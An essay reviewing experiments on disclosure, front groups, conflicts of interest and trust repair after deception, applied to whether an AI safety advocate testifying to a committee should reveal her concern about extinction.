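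The largest body of evidence on disclosure concerns sponsored content, advertising that looks like ordinary articles, videos or posts. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled 57 data sets. When a label told people that a company had paid for the content, they thought less of the brand and of the source, found the content less credible, and resisted it more. An earlier review of 21 studies, *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising* (Boerman and Van Reijmersdal), had found the effects on brand attitudes inconclusive, so the negative result became clear only once there were more studies to combine.

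Eisend and colleagues also found that a label can help people recognize an advertisement and help them understand that somebody wants to change their minds. Recognizing the advertisement made people remember the brand better but didn't affect their opinion of it, while understanding the intent did. This is bad news for the witness, because her disclosure would mostly concern intent. But people who read a disguised advertisement start out mistaken about what it is, and a senator hearing testimony doesn't.

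The size of the penalty also depends on timing, which Campbell, Mohr and Verlegh studied in 2013. Eisend and colleagues cite them for the finding that disclosure can reduce people's memory of a brand. Campbell and her colleagues explained this as "flexible correction", meaning that people who realize someone tried to influence them adjust their answers to cancel the influence. Someone who learns about the sponsor at the start can be on guard throughout, as if forewarned, while someone who learns at the end can only correct an impression that has already formed. In the pooled studies, timing does change the effects, but those studies concern brands in films, blogs and similar media. If the witness waits until her last minute to mention extinction, she asks the committee to reconsider the previous nine minutes, which makes her disclosure closer to admitted framing than to candor.

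Many disclosures do little harm because people miss them. Boerman and Van Reijmersdal found that awareness of sponsorship labels is rather low. *Investigating the effects of sponsorship and forewarning disclosures on recipients' reactance* (2020) reports an experiment in which the label had more effect when participants had also received a warning meant to put them on alert. They distrusted the content more, which increased their reactance. A speaker who announces her motive to a quiet room can't count on people missing it.

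### What disclosure does to the speaker

When an adviser has money at stake, disclosure can change the advice as well as how listeners respond to it. Someone has a conflict of interest when their personal gain is at odds with their professional duty. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on such conflicts relies on disclosure. The idea is that listeners will then discount the advice by about the right amount.

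Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain gives the details in a dissertation of the same name. The researchers divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it from about three feet away for about ten seconds and had the adviser's written suggestion. All estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In half of the cases where the adviser gained from a high guess, the estimator saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid.

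| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy, disclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, hidden | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
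| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict inflated their suggestions by about $3 over what they privately believed, and advisers with a disclosed conflict inflated them by about $7. Estimators did discount the disclosed advice more, by roughly $2.50, but the advice itself had risen by $4. They made bigger errors and earned less, and the advisers earned more, though both differences in earnings fell just short of statistical significance. (The estimators' average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, since the jars held $18.16 on average. This is a coincidence. Students tended to guess too low, and inflated advice pushed the average up while their individual guesses got worse.)

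Because that tendency made the first result unclear, Cain and his coauthors ran a second experiment, in which 261 participants estimated the sale prices of real houses. Advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand and kept the same partner for four rounds. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested about $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested about $255,000. This time disclosure made the estimators discount the advice significantly, but Cain reports effects on earnings similar to those in the first experiment.

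Cain and his coauthors offer two explanations for the advisers' behavior. An adviser who expects listeners to discount his advice may inflate it to compensate, which they call strategic exaggeration. Or he may feel less guilty about misleading people once they have been warned, which they call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines both explanations again. Either could affect an advocate. A witness who has told the committee that she is worried about extinction may feel entitled to quote the highest fraud estimate she can find, because everyone now knows where she stands. If a staffer checks the number, the witness will damage her reputation for accuracy and lose much of the credit she earned by being candid.

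Listeners find it hard to ignore what they have heard, even when they know they should. In another experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students general knowledge questions, such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some students read a warning that whoever supplied the number was trying to make them answer too high, or too low. Students' answers shifted strongly toward the suggested number, and the warnings made no significant difference.

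Later work by Sunita Sah and her coauthors found that disclosure can lower people's trust in advice and still increase the pressure on them to follow it. Cain's explanation is that once an adviser discloses an interest, people feel awkward about refusing to satisfy it. For example, a patient whose doctor mentions a referral fee might worry that saying no looks like an accusation. A senator seems unlikely to pass a bill out of politeness to a witness, but a donor meeting an advocate in person might well give for that reason.

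These results suggest that speakers who disclose a financial interest lose surprisingly little, and that most of the harm falls on their listeners. The same may not be true of someone who admits a hidden fear.

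## What happens when someone else reveals the hidden motive?

The witness who leads with fraud and jobs risks having a reporter or an opponent tell the committee about their concern with extinction. The courtroom experiments include a similar case, in which the prosecutor brings up the defendant's past, but jurors already know whose side each lawyer is on. A group that campaigns under a misleading name is a closer match, because it hides who is speaking and what they want.

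### Front groups

A front group is an organization whose name or public face hides its sponsor's interest. *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) used three real American examples. The National Wetlands Coalition, whose sponsors included Exxon-Mobil, opposed federal limits on developing wetlands. Citizens for Better Medicare, whose sponsors included Merck, opposed federal control of prescription prices. Keep America Beautiful, whose sponsors included Pepsi-Cola, favored education and voluntary cleanups to reduce litter and opposed regulation. In the researchers' view, each name suggested support for a goal while the group opposed government action to achieve it.

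They expected this to work because most people pay little attention to public policy. Someone who skims a press release from the National Wetlands Coalition may think only that he likes wetlands and so probably agrees with the group.

To test this, the researchers followed 204 students at three Midwestern universities for four weeks in April. They gave each student an issue on which the student already favored government action.

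- In the first week, students rated the issue, the front group and its sponsor.
- In the second, 116 of them read a general warning about front groups, and the other 88 read an unrelated column about swearing in politics.
- In the third, everyone read a press release from the front group that didn't mention the sponsor.
- In the fourth, everyone read a news story that named the sponsor and explained what the group really wanted.

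Students repeated their ratings right after reading the press release and again after the news story. The table shows the averages on 7-point scales.

| What students rated | At the start | After the press release | After the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government action on the issue | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Front group's credibility | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Front group's reputation | 4.57 | 4.87 | 3.94 |
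| Sponsor's credibility | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |
| Sponsor's reputation | 5.08 | 5.23 | 4.55 |

The campaign worked while students didn't know about the sponsor. Their support for government action fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and they thought better of the front group. Their ratings of the sponsor did not change significantly. After the news story, support for government action returned almost to where it had started, but ratings of the front group and the sponsor fell well below their starting points.

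The sponsors therefore risked damaging their reputations with no chance of improving them. An AI safety nonprofit would be in the same position if it secretly paid for a campaign called, say, Parents Against Deepfakes. People might come to like the campaign, but the nonprofit's own reputation could only stay the same or get worse.

Exposure changed trust much more than it changed agreement. Between the third and fourth weeks, the front group's credibility fell by nearly one point (more than 0.8 standard deviations), while opinion on the issue moved by about 0.2 points. Students also rated each group's "image", which covered qualities such as being well managed and innovative. Image ratings fell only from 4.52 to 4.31 and stayed slightly above their starting point. So students seem to have marked the groups down mostly for dishonesty rather than incompetence, which is roughly the difference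 between integrity and ability.

Pfau and colleagues conclude that exposure totally negates a front group's influence. Their averages by group suggest that this was true only of the students they had warned. Those students went from 5.62 to 5.45 after the press release and then to 5.70 after the exposure, so they ended up slightly more in favor of government action than before. Students who had received no warning went from 5.51 to 5.13 and then only to 5.27, so exposure undid a little over a third of the campaign's effect on them. With 88 students the exact fraction could easily be off, but they are the better guide to real life, where few people hear a general warning about front groups two weeks before a newspaper exposes one. (The researchers attributed the warning to an invented organization called Citizens for Corporate Responsibility, which means they used something like a front group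 to warn people about front groups.)

If the same held in a committee room, exposure might hurt the witness's reputation more than her case. Members might think less of her but still believe some of what she told them about fraud. That outcome would be acceptable to a witness who needed one vote and never planned to come back.

The changes in opinion are less certain than the changes in trust, because every student read a front group's press release, leaving no comparison group. The researchers picked issues that students had just rated favorably, and people who give a high rating once tend to give a slightly lower one the next time, whatever they read in between. The effect of a press release may also wear off within a week on its own, which would look like a recovery after the front group was exposed. Neither problem could easily explain the much larger fall in credibility.

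### How much of the damage came from hiding?

No student in the experiment read a candid press release, one that named the sponsor from the start, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from the concealment.

If Merck had put its own name on the press release about Medicare, the students who read it would probably still have thought less of the company, because they all favored price controls and Merck was campaigning against them. The fall in Merck's ratings after the exposure combines this disappointment with any resentment at the disguise and the general effect of reading a critical news story. If disappointment accounts for most of the fall, Merck would have done about as badly by being open, and the disguised campaign would at least have changed some minds before it was exposed. If the disguise accounts for most of it, Merck would have done much better to sign. The experiment shows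 only that an exposed sponsor ends up worse off than if it had not campaigned at all. Testing whether open sponsorship is better would have required one more group of students and three more press releases.

A British survey on tobacco money comes somewhat closer to the missing comparison. For *The UK public's trust in tobacco industry involvement in science*, researchers at the University of Bath and elsewhere recruited 1,580 adults in October 2020 and randomly assigned each to read about one of three organizations that fund science on smoking: the cigarette company Philip Morris International, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, or the charity Cancer Research UK. The foundation describes itself as independent, and Philip Morris had originally pledged it $1 billion over 12 years. The researchers took the descriptions from the organizations' websites and did not at first tell participants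 who funded the foundation.

Participants then rated how much they trusted the organization's scientists, its findings and the way it would use them. The researchers excluded people who had no opinion on at least one question, leaving 1,337 participants. Trust averaged 5.79 for Cancer Research UK, 5.04 for the foundation and 4.66 for Philip Morris.

People trusted tobacco-funded science about 0.4 points more when it appeared to come from an independent foundation. Hiding the funding may not explain the whole gap, because people may trust a foundation that says it wants to end smoking more than a company that sells cigarettes, even when they know where the money comes from.

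The researchers then told the foundation's readers about its funding and asked the same questions again. Trust in the competence of its scientists didn't change, but trust in their honesty and goodwill fell, as did trust in the findings and in the foundation's use of them. Judging by the test statistics, each fall was about a quarter of the standard deviation of the changes in people's answers between the two rounds. That seems small, given that the readers had just learned that a cigarette company was paying for research on smoking.

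One reason may be that participants got a plain statement about funding, while the students in the front-group experiment read a news story about deception. Participants had also answered the same questions a few minutes earlier and may have wanted to look consistent. Still, as in the front-group experiment, revealing a hidden backer damaged the organization's perceived honesty and left its perceived competence mostly intact.

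The harm also depended on the audience. People with more conservative views trusted Philip Morris more to begin with (a correlation of 0.33), and their trust in the foundation fell less when they learned about its funding. Presumably, a hidden backer is less of a shock to people who don't much mind the backer. A senator already worried about extinction might hardly mind learning that the witness shares that worry, and might even be pleased, so the risk comes from senators who find the idea absurd.

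### Motives that listeners guess

Listeners may work out a hidden motive without anyone exposing it. A senator might wonder why someone from an AI safety institute has come to talk about phone scams, and guess the real reason.

Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier tested what happens to companies in this position. Coppock (2003), in *Coming Clean*, describes their experiment, in which 160 students read about unnamed companies that sold baby food, software, athletic apparel or health insurance and ran programs for the public good. For example, the software company urged its employees to tutor people who couldn't use computers and offered to pay them for their time. In one version, the company hoped only to help solve a social problem. In another, it admitted that it also hoped to expand the market for its software. The researchers also varied how obvious the company's own benefit was. Students rated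 each company on qualities such as trustworthiness and sincerity.

| | Company claimed only a public motive | Company also admitted its own interest |
|---|---|---|
| Its self-interest was obvious | Lowest ratings | No apparent harm from admitting it |
| Its self-interest was not obvious | Better ratings | Somewhat worse ratings |

Admitting self-interest did no apparent harm when students could already see it, and the worst ratings went to companies that had an obvious interest and claimed to have none. A simple dislike of self-interest therefore doesn't explain both rows. Forehand and Grier concluded that the harm comes from a mismatch between the motive a company states and the motive people attribute to it. For example, most of us don't mind if a software company sells more software as a result of teaching computing, unless it pretends it never considered that benefit.

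This explains the top row of the table better than the bottom one. When students hadn't noticed the company's interest, the admission created no mismatch, since the company was telling them exactly what it wanted, but its ratings still fell. The motive itself must do some harm when it comes as news. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Perception of Deception* reports that companies were only marginally better off keeping quiet in this case, so the harm was probably small. But few people would be surprised to learn that a company wants customers, whereas a senator might be startled to learn that the witness thinks everyone could die.

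The penalty for a mismatch was strongest when students thought about the company's reasons before they rated it. To notice a mismatch, you have to compare the motive the company states with the one you think it has, and many people reading about a tutoring program won't bother to work out the second. Forehand and Grier asked students "Why do you think the company started this program?" Students who consider that question first already have an answer when they judge the company's sincerity, so the official explanation looks incomplete. Students who rate the company first may never have compared the two motives.

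Committee hearings are close to the first case, since politicians routinely wonder what a witness wants, and a staff member may have written a memo on it. If members already associate AI safety groups with fears of extinction, the top row of the table applies, and the witness would do worse by leaving that concern out. If they have never heard of such groups, the bottom row applies, and she would do slightly better by leaving it out, as long as nobody tells them about it. An advocate could find out which row applies by asking a few staffers what they think her organization is worried about.

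Suspicion comes between noticing that a motive might be hidden and deciding that it is. Panigyraki and Polyportis (2024) review the research on it in *Effects of consumer suspicion*. They define suspicion as entertaining ulterior motives that could explain what someone is doing, a definition they trace partly to Steven Fein. People ordinarily take behavior at face value, and assume that someone who praises a product likes it. Fein argued in 1996 that suspicious people instead think actively and systematically about why the person might be praising the product.

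Many researchers have used "suspicion" and "distrust" interchangeably, but a person who distrusts a speaker has already judged him negatively, while a suspicious person considers several explanations and puts off judgment until he knows more. Panigyraki and Polyportis describe a brain-imaging study by Craig and colleagues which found that uncertainty peaked at moderate levels of suspicion. People who read clearly innocent or highly suspicious claims were fairly sure of their view.

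A senator who has heard a rumor about the witness may be in this middle state, looking for information to settle the question. He may ask her directly, and her answer could still settle it in her favor. A senator who has read a full exposé has probably already made up his mind. The review includes no experiment resembling a hearing, but it suggests that a witness who plans to admit her motive late is better off admitting it while people are still only wondering about it.

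Suspicion could also harm an advocate who has little to hide. A suspicious senator may imagine motives worse than her real one, such as a payment from a rival company. If she tells him that she fears human extinction, he might think her eccentric, but he can stop wondering whether someone is paying her.

### Getting caught using AI

The experiments by Schilke and Reimann cover all three situations: saying nothing, disclosing and being exposed. They concern the use of AI tools at work, not AI safety advocacy.

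Disclosing AI use reduced trust by a fairly large amount. According to the University of Arizona, students trusted a professor 16 percent less when they learned that he graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less. Trust fell even when the disclosure was worded more gently, such as by saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed the result, and it fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. It also fell among people who used AI often, although evaluators who liked new technology and thought AI accurate reacted less strongly.

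Schilke describes exposure by a third party, such as someone who runs the work through an AI detector, as the worst possible outcome for trust. The university's summary includes no figure for how much worse exposure is than disclosure, though that would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to disclose. In an article for the University of Arizona, the two researchers concluded that being upfront may ultimately be the better policy, since hiding something may do more damage than the thing hidden. That is good advice for people who are likely to get caught, but on the same results, someone very unlikely to get caught would keep more trust by saying nothing.

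Comparing the three situations helps to separate two kinds of damage. The gap between saying nothing and disclosing is mostly damage from the fact itself, and the gap between disclosing and being exposed is mostly damage from having hidden it. These experiments found both. The front-group experiment couldn't separate them, and in Forehand and Grier's experiment nobody exposed the motive.

In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann argue that people distrust someone who discloses AI use because the practice seems illegitimate, meaning that it doesn't fit their idea of how the job should be done. They asked 130 Americans to imagine that an acquaintance in human resources had told them she was using ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate. When the researchers asked them about different kinds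 of inappropriateness, they tended to complain that the practice was unusual, that she wasn't doing her job properly, or that it was insincere. The other 54, more than 40 percent, had no concerns.

In the main experiment, 94 participants imagined working at a warehouse company and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Half saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the other half saw an ordinary loading symbol. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second (d = 0.46). The difference was only just statistically significant (p = .03), but the researchers report that a second experiment confirmed the pattern.

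Participants who learned about the director's use of ChatGPT also rated his way of working as less typical and him as less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think people first notice that the practice is unusual, which then makes them question whether the director cares about his job and means what he says. Their statistical model fits this order, but they acknowledge that they measured these impressions without varying them, so the order could be different.

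They also claim that disclosure itself lowers trust, beyond the effect of revealing something negative. The warehouse experiment can't show that, because participants who saw the loading symbol had no reason to think of ChatGPT. The two groups therefore differed both in whether the director disclosed something and in whether they believed he had used AI. Schilke described the problem more simply when the first paper came out, saying that the benefit of being transparent can be smaller than the penalty for what you reveal.

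Other research suggests that the use of AI itself matters a lot. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed 547 people a message and varied who they said had written it. They found what they call an "AI penalty" both for messages that AI had written and for messages that a person had written with its help. But *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) concludes that not all notes disclosing AI use reduce trust. Its 40 participants read news articles with no note about AI, a one-line note or a detailed one, but the sample is too small to settle when such notes do reduce trust.

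If Schilke and Reimann are right about legitimacy, only part of their explanation would apply to the committee witness. Senators may well find fear of extinction unusual, and that could make them look at her more closely. But they are unlikely to decide that she lacks commitment, since people who fear extinction tend to work hard to prevent it. They are also unlikely to think her insincere for disclosing that fear. They might doubt her judgment, but that is a concern about ability, and these experiments on letters and grading provide little evidence about it.

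The theory also implies that the penalty shrinks as a practice becomes normal, because people stop noticing it. The witness could try to make her fear seem less unusual by mentioning the hundreds of AI scientists and researchers who have signed a public warning about extinction. Nobody seems to have tested whether this helps, but the point is true and easy to make.

### Why hiding something makes it worse

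The second harm, which comes from having hidden the fact, needs its own explanation, because the senator learns the same thing about the witness's fears from an exposé that he would have learned from her.

Jordan and colleagues asked in 2017 why people dislike hypocrites so much, often more than people who do the same thing openly. One example is a man who lectures his colleagues about dodging train fares and then rides without a ticket. The researchers argued that people dislike him because condemning fare dodgers falsely signals that he buys tickets himself. In their experiments, people judged hypocrites even more harshly than people who lied directly about their own behavior, but were much more forgiving toward "honest hypocrites", who condemned something but admitted that they did it too, and so didn't mislead anyone.

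Schilke and Reimann cite the same work as suggesting that seeming inauthentic can hurt a person more than holding values that others disagree with. That would support candor. A committee that disagrees with the witness about extinction might still think better of her than one that found out she had misrepresented herself.

The idea of a false signal can still apply to the witness, even though she isn't a hypocrite in the ordinary sense, since she neither commits fraud nor wants others to. It predicts that exposure will hurt her more if she signaled the wrong motive strongly. If she presents the fraud figures and says the bill would help, she has signaled that she thinks fraud is a problem, which is true. Listeners may assume it is her main concern, but she has done little to encourage them. If she opens with a story about her grandmother losing her savings to a cloned voice, and says this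 is what brought her to Washington, she has sent a strong signal, and the committee will have good reason to feel cheated when it learns otherwise.

The front groups were closer to the second case. A company that opposes wetland rules under the name National Wetlands Coalition is implying the opposite of what it wants, as well as leaving out its main reason. The witness does want less fraud, and her bill would reduce it, so exposure would probably damage her credibility less than it damaged the front groups', other things being equal.

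Forehand and Grier's results fit this explanation fairly well. Companies got their worst ratings when they claimed a purely public motive that students could see was incomplete, and a company that makes such a claim is asking for moral credit. The tobacco survey fits less clearly. Participants trusted the foundation's honesty less once they knew about its funding, but they would probably have trusted any organization less for taking money from a cigarette company, whatever it had said about itself.

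Direct questions matter for the same reason. If a senator asks an advocate who has only talked about fraud what worries her most, she can say extinction without contradicting herself. If she says fraud, she has gone from omitting her main concern to lying about it, and whoever exposes her will have a recording of the lie.

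## Can trust be rebuilt after people feel deceived?

Suppose a newspaper reports that the witness's main fear is extinction, and she is due back before the same committee next spring. She can apologize or promise to be more open, or she can simply behave well and hope members notice. Schweitzer and colleagues tested both approaches in their money game.

### Bad behavior with and without a lie

The 262 students in that game each played seven rounds with the same unseen partner, deciding each time whether to pass him $6. He kept all of the tripled money in rounds 1 and 2 and shared it equally after that. Half the students received a handwritten note before round 1 promising to return $12, and another before round 2 promising that this time he really would return $12. The other half received no notes in those rounds. After each round, everyone learned what the partner had chosen, even if they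 had kept their own money, so both halves saw the same behavior.

The lies worked at first. Among students who got no further messages, those with a lying partner passed their money 71 percent of the time in the first two rounds, against 45 percent of those whose partner had sent no notes. (These rates can be calculated from the players' average earnings.) By round 3, both groups had been cheated twice and passed equally often. The partner then started returning $9, and the groups' passing rates diverged. The differences below come from the researchers' statistical model.

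| Round | Students whose partner had lied, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| 2 | Passed more often, by 35 percentage points |
| 3 | No difference |
| 4 | Passed less often, by 15 points |
| 5 | Passed less often, by 30 points |
| 6 | Passed less often, by 36 points |

Students whose partner had merely been greedy soon began to trust him again, while many of those whose partner had also lied went on keeping their money.

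In Schweitzer and colleagues' seven-round experiment, trust harmed by deception hadn't recovered after four rounds of good behavior. They conclude that it never fully recovers, but seven rounds are too few to show that. They extended the model's curve beyond round 6 to the point where it levels off. The estimated gap there is 37 points, but with a standard error of 17, the true gap could be anywhere from a few points to about 70.

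The notes also persuaded more students to pass, so more students in that group lost money, and some of their later distrust may come from the loss rather than the lie. On the other hand, students who passed in the early rounds tended to recover faster, probably because they were more trusting to begin with.

Lying was more profitable than sending no notes only for a partner who planned to leave early. Averaged over all versions of the game, a lying partner would have earned $12.10 a round in rounds 1 and 2, compared with $8.53 for one who sent no notes. In rounds 3 to 6, the liar would have earned only $3.95, compared with $6.48. In total, the liar would have been ahead after round 4 but about $3 behind after round 6.

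### Promises and apologies

Before round 3, each student received a promise that the partner would return $9 every round, an apology for having taken so much, both, or neither. The table shows how often students passed their money in rounds 3 to 6, again calculated from average earnings.

| Message before round 3 | Partner had not lied | Partner had lied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 36% |
| Apology | 62% | 39% |
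| Promise | 85% | 47% |
| Apology and promise | 79% | 50% |

Even after an apology and a promise, the liar did slightly worse than a greedy partner who had said nothing. The gap was larger in students' final ratings of the partner's honesty, integrity and reliability. On a scale from 1 to 7, the liar who apologized and promised averaged 2.64, while the silent greedy partner averaged 3.48.

In round 3, before students had seen any good behavior, a promise raised passing by 58 points if the partner hadn't lied, but by only about 7 points if the partner had. The small effect after a lie is not surprising, since those students had already received two promises from the same person. Even when the partner hadn't lied, most of the gain had disappeared by round 6, because students could then judge the partner by the money they got back.

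The apology made no significant difference in either column. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that it gave no explanation and offered no money back. It also apologized for taking too much but did not mention the lies. A witness who hid her motives would make the same mistake if she said she was sorry for any confusion. Saying "I should have told you last year why I was here" would at least apologize for the deception, though the experiment can't show how much better that would work.

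Small differences in the table mean little, because each group had only 30 to 39 students. In rounds 1 and 2, before any of these messages arrived, the four groups whose partner hadn't lied passed between 32 and 58 percent of the time, although the researchers had treated them identically. So we can't conclude, for example, that adding an apology to a promise makes the promise less effective.

Neither column fits the witness well. The left-hand column describes someone who was openly selfish and deceived no one. The right-hand column is probably too harsh, because she made the committee no false promise and took nothing from it. But the more strongly she signaled that concern about fraud was her motive, the better the right-hand column fits her.

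### Does it matter when the breach comes?

The partner in this game cheated in the first round, which may be the worst time to do it. *Getting Off on the Wrong Foot* (Lount, Zhong and colleagues, 2008) reports two experiments, with 138 and 108 students, that varied when the partner cheated. The students played a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. They do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each is tempted to defect and exploit the other. The partner was a computer program that defected twice at the start, twice after five rounds of cooperation, twice after ten, or never. It then cooperated for 30 rounds, and before the last ten the researchers told students how many rounds remained. The table shows how often students cooperated in those last ten.

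| When the partner defected | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 69% | 61% |
| Rounds 6 and 7 | 77% | 82% |
| Rounds 11 and 12 | 92% | 86% |
| Never | 88% | 83% |

Ten cooperative rounds protected the partner almost completely in both experiments. Five rounds gave the same protection in the second experiment, but not clearly in the first. After a bad start, 30 rounds of unbroken cooperation did not make up the difference.

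In the second experiment the researchers also asked students about their feelings and their opinion of the partner. Students whose partner had just defected were angry, but the anger faded and did not explain how they behaved later. Their later behavior was explained by their opinion of the partner right after the defection. People who defect at the start seem to be judged as the kind of person who defects, while those who defect later seem to have built up some goodwill first.

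The last round is especially informative because players no longer have future cooperation to protect. In the two experiments combined, students who had experienced a breach at any time cooperated less in that round than students who hadn't (d = 0.22). Lount and colleagues take this as evidence that any breach leaves some distrust, even when cooperation seems to have recovered. The evidence is weak, because their p-value of .04 counts only differences in the expected direction, and a two-sided test would give about .08. If the effect is real, a senator might work with the witness again without ever fully trusting her.

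It isn't clear whether an exposed advocate has committed an early breach or a late one. Suppose she first testified five years ago and a reporter exposes her today. Members have had five good years with her, which ought to protect her. But when they learn that she held back her main reason from the start, they may reconsider everything she told them, whereas a defection in round 11 of a game doesn't change what happened in the first ten rounds. Players in the games discovered each breach as soon as it happened, so the results don't show which effect would be stronger.

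### Apology, denial and a trap

When the reporter calls for comment, the witness has to decide whether to admit the charge. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, compared admitting a charge with denying it in an experiment with 200 students, most of them in graduate business courses. The students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a video of a recruiter interviewing a candidate. The recruiter said that people at the candidate's last firm had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In one version, the accusation was that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and in another, that she had done it on purpose. The candidate then either apologized and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

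Apologizing generally worked better when the job candidate was accused of ignorance, and denial worked better when she was accused of dishonesty. The effect was clearest in students' ratings of her integrity and smaller in their willingness to hire her and give her responsibilities. There was no significant effect on two other measures, including how far students would put themselves at risk by relying on her.

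Kim and colleagues explain this by how people interpret good and bad behavior. A single success is good evidence of competence, since an incompetent person couldn't have managed it, while a single failure may just be a bad day. One honest act proves little, because dishonest people also behave honestly much of the time, for example when someone is watching. But people assume that only a dishonest person would commit a dishonest act. The researchers compare a batter who hits one home run, and is seen as a home run hitter even after striking out, with a person who embezzles once and is seen as an embezzler for years.

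When an accountant apologizes for not knowing the rules, people don't hold it against her for long, and they believe she can learn. If she apologizes for cheating, she confirms that she was dishonest, and her promise to behave better counts for little because a dishonest person would promise the same thing.

An exposed advocate would be lying if she denied concealing her motive. Denial would also be risky, although the first experiment suggests using it after an apparent failure of honesty such as this one. In a second experiment, after the accused person responded, Kim and colleagues revealed whether she was guilty. If she was, she did better if she had apologized than if she had denied it. Denial therefore helps people who are innocent or whose guilt never comes out. An advocate whose emails are already in the newspaper is in neither group, so she would do better to apologize, though she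 may still end up worse off than she was before the story.

The witness might present her omission as a misjudgment, not a lie. She could tell the committee, "I thought you would stop listening if I mentioned extinction, and I was wrong about that." People forgive misjudgments more easily than lies. But this explanation is honest only if that was her real reason, and members may not accept it. In the experiment, the recruiter told students which kind of charge it was, but in a hearing her opponents would call the omission a deception.

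Denial also worked better in earlier experiments about politicians, which Kim and colleagues review. Sigal and colleagues showed participants a simulated debate in which one candidate accused the other of sexual or financial misconduct. The accused candidate won more votes and seemed more honest when he denied it than when he apologized. Riordan, Marlin and Kellogg got a similar result with invented reports about a senator who had taken a bribe.

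These results seem to contradict the experiments in which politicians gained by confessing first. Timing probably explains the difference, because after an accusation a politician can only confirm or dispute what people have already heard. An advocate who waits for a reporter to call has therefore lost the chance to make the kind of confession that earned the most credit.

### Companies

Fuoli et al. note that crisis communication researchers have usually regarded an apology as the best way to restore a company's image, but experiments on trust between individuals have consistently found that denial works better when someone is accused of deliberately abusing another person's trust for personal gain.

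ASU News' *When companies say 'sorry,' it doesn't always help their reputation* (2021) is an interview with a researcher whose team coded whether real companies apologized, made excuses or denied responsibility after a crisis, then tracked how the media talked about them for seven days. The researcher explained that an apology can make things worse because the company is admitting that it lacked integrity, the same mechanism Kim and colleagues propose.

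There are two reasons to be cautious about this. Companies choose how to respond, and those with the clearest guilt may be the most likely to apologize, so their bad coverage may reflect what they did rather than the apology. And a week is too short to see what happens to a company whose denial turns out to be false. A tobacco company that denied a hidden payment might look better than one that apologized, but only until somebody published the contract.

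Most of this research concerns people or firms that gained something for themselves. An advocate who hid her fear of extinction to get a safety bill passed is in a different position, unless members think she did it to protect her career. If they accept that she had nothing to gain, an apology might hurt her less than it hurt the accountant, but Kim and colleagues' first experiment didn't vary the motive.

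### Do some people take deception less seriously?

People can judge the same deception differently. In *Perceptions of High Integrity Can Persist After Deception* (Haselhuhn, Schweitzer and Kray, 2017), participants negotiated and then learned that the other side had deceived them. Those who believed that people can improve as negotiators lowered their opinion of the deceiver's integrity, while those who believed that negotiating ability is fixed kept their first impression.

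Those who believed that people can change were less forgiving, which may seem surprising. They were more likely to see the deception as an ethical violation, while those who believed in fixed traits were not. People who have already decided what someone is like may not change their minds much in response to new evidence.

This experiment concerns how far trust falls, and the same beliefs could have the opposite effect when trust is being rebuilt. If the witness starts opening her testimony with extinction, a senator who thinks people change has a reason to take notice. A senator who thinks character is fixed, and has already decided that she is a schemer, has little reason to. His belief could help her only if he had a good opinion of her to begin with. She can't choose which kind of senator she gets, so the finding is more useful for explaining why reactions to an exposé vary than for planning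 a response to one.

### Well-meant lies

People sometimes hide information for the good of those they hide it from. An official might play down a danger to prevent panic, and some doctors give dying patients a more hopeful prognosis than the evidence supports. An advocate might likewise say that she kept quiet about extinction because passing a bill would help the public more than frightening them.

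Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial lies*, found that lies that benefit the person deceived can increase trust. In their first experiment, each participant dealt with a "sender" who had seen a coin land on heads. If the sender told the truth, they would probably earn $2 and the participant nothing. If the sender lied and said tails, they would probably earn $1.75 and the participant $1. Participants, who knew none of this, picked heads or tails, and 89 percent followed the sender's message. The researchers then told them everything, including whether the sender had lied.

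After that, participants received $1, which they could keep or pass to the same sender. Passing turned it into $3, and the sender could return half or keep it all. Of those whose sender had lied to help them, 56 percent passed the dollar, compared with 32 percent of those whose sender had told the truth and taken the money. The participants who had been lied to knew it, and rated their senders 5.37 for deceptiveness on a 7-point scale, compared with 2.88 for the truthful senders.

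Gratitude doesn't explain the result, because it also held in a second experiment where 257 people only watched the sender deal with someone else. Of these observers, 39 percent trusted the helpful liar, compared with 21 percent for the selfish truth-teller. The result also held when the lie cost the sender nothing or earned the sender a little extra.

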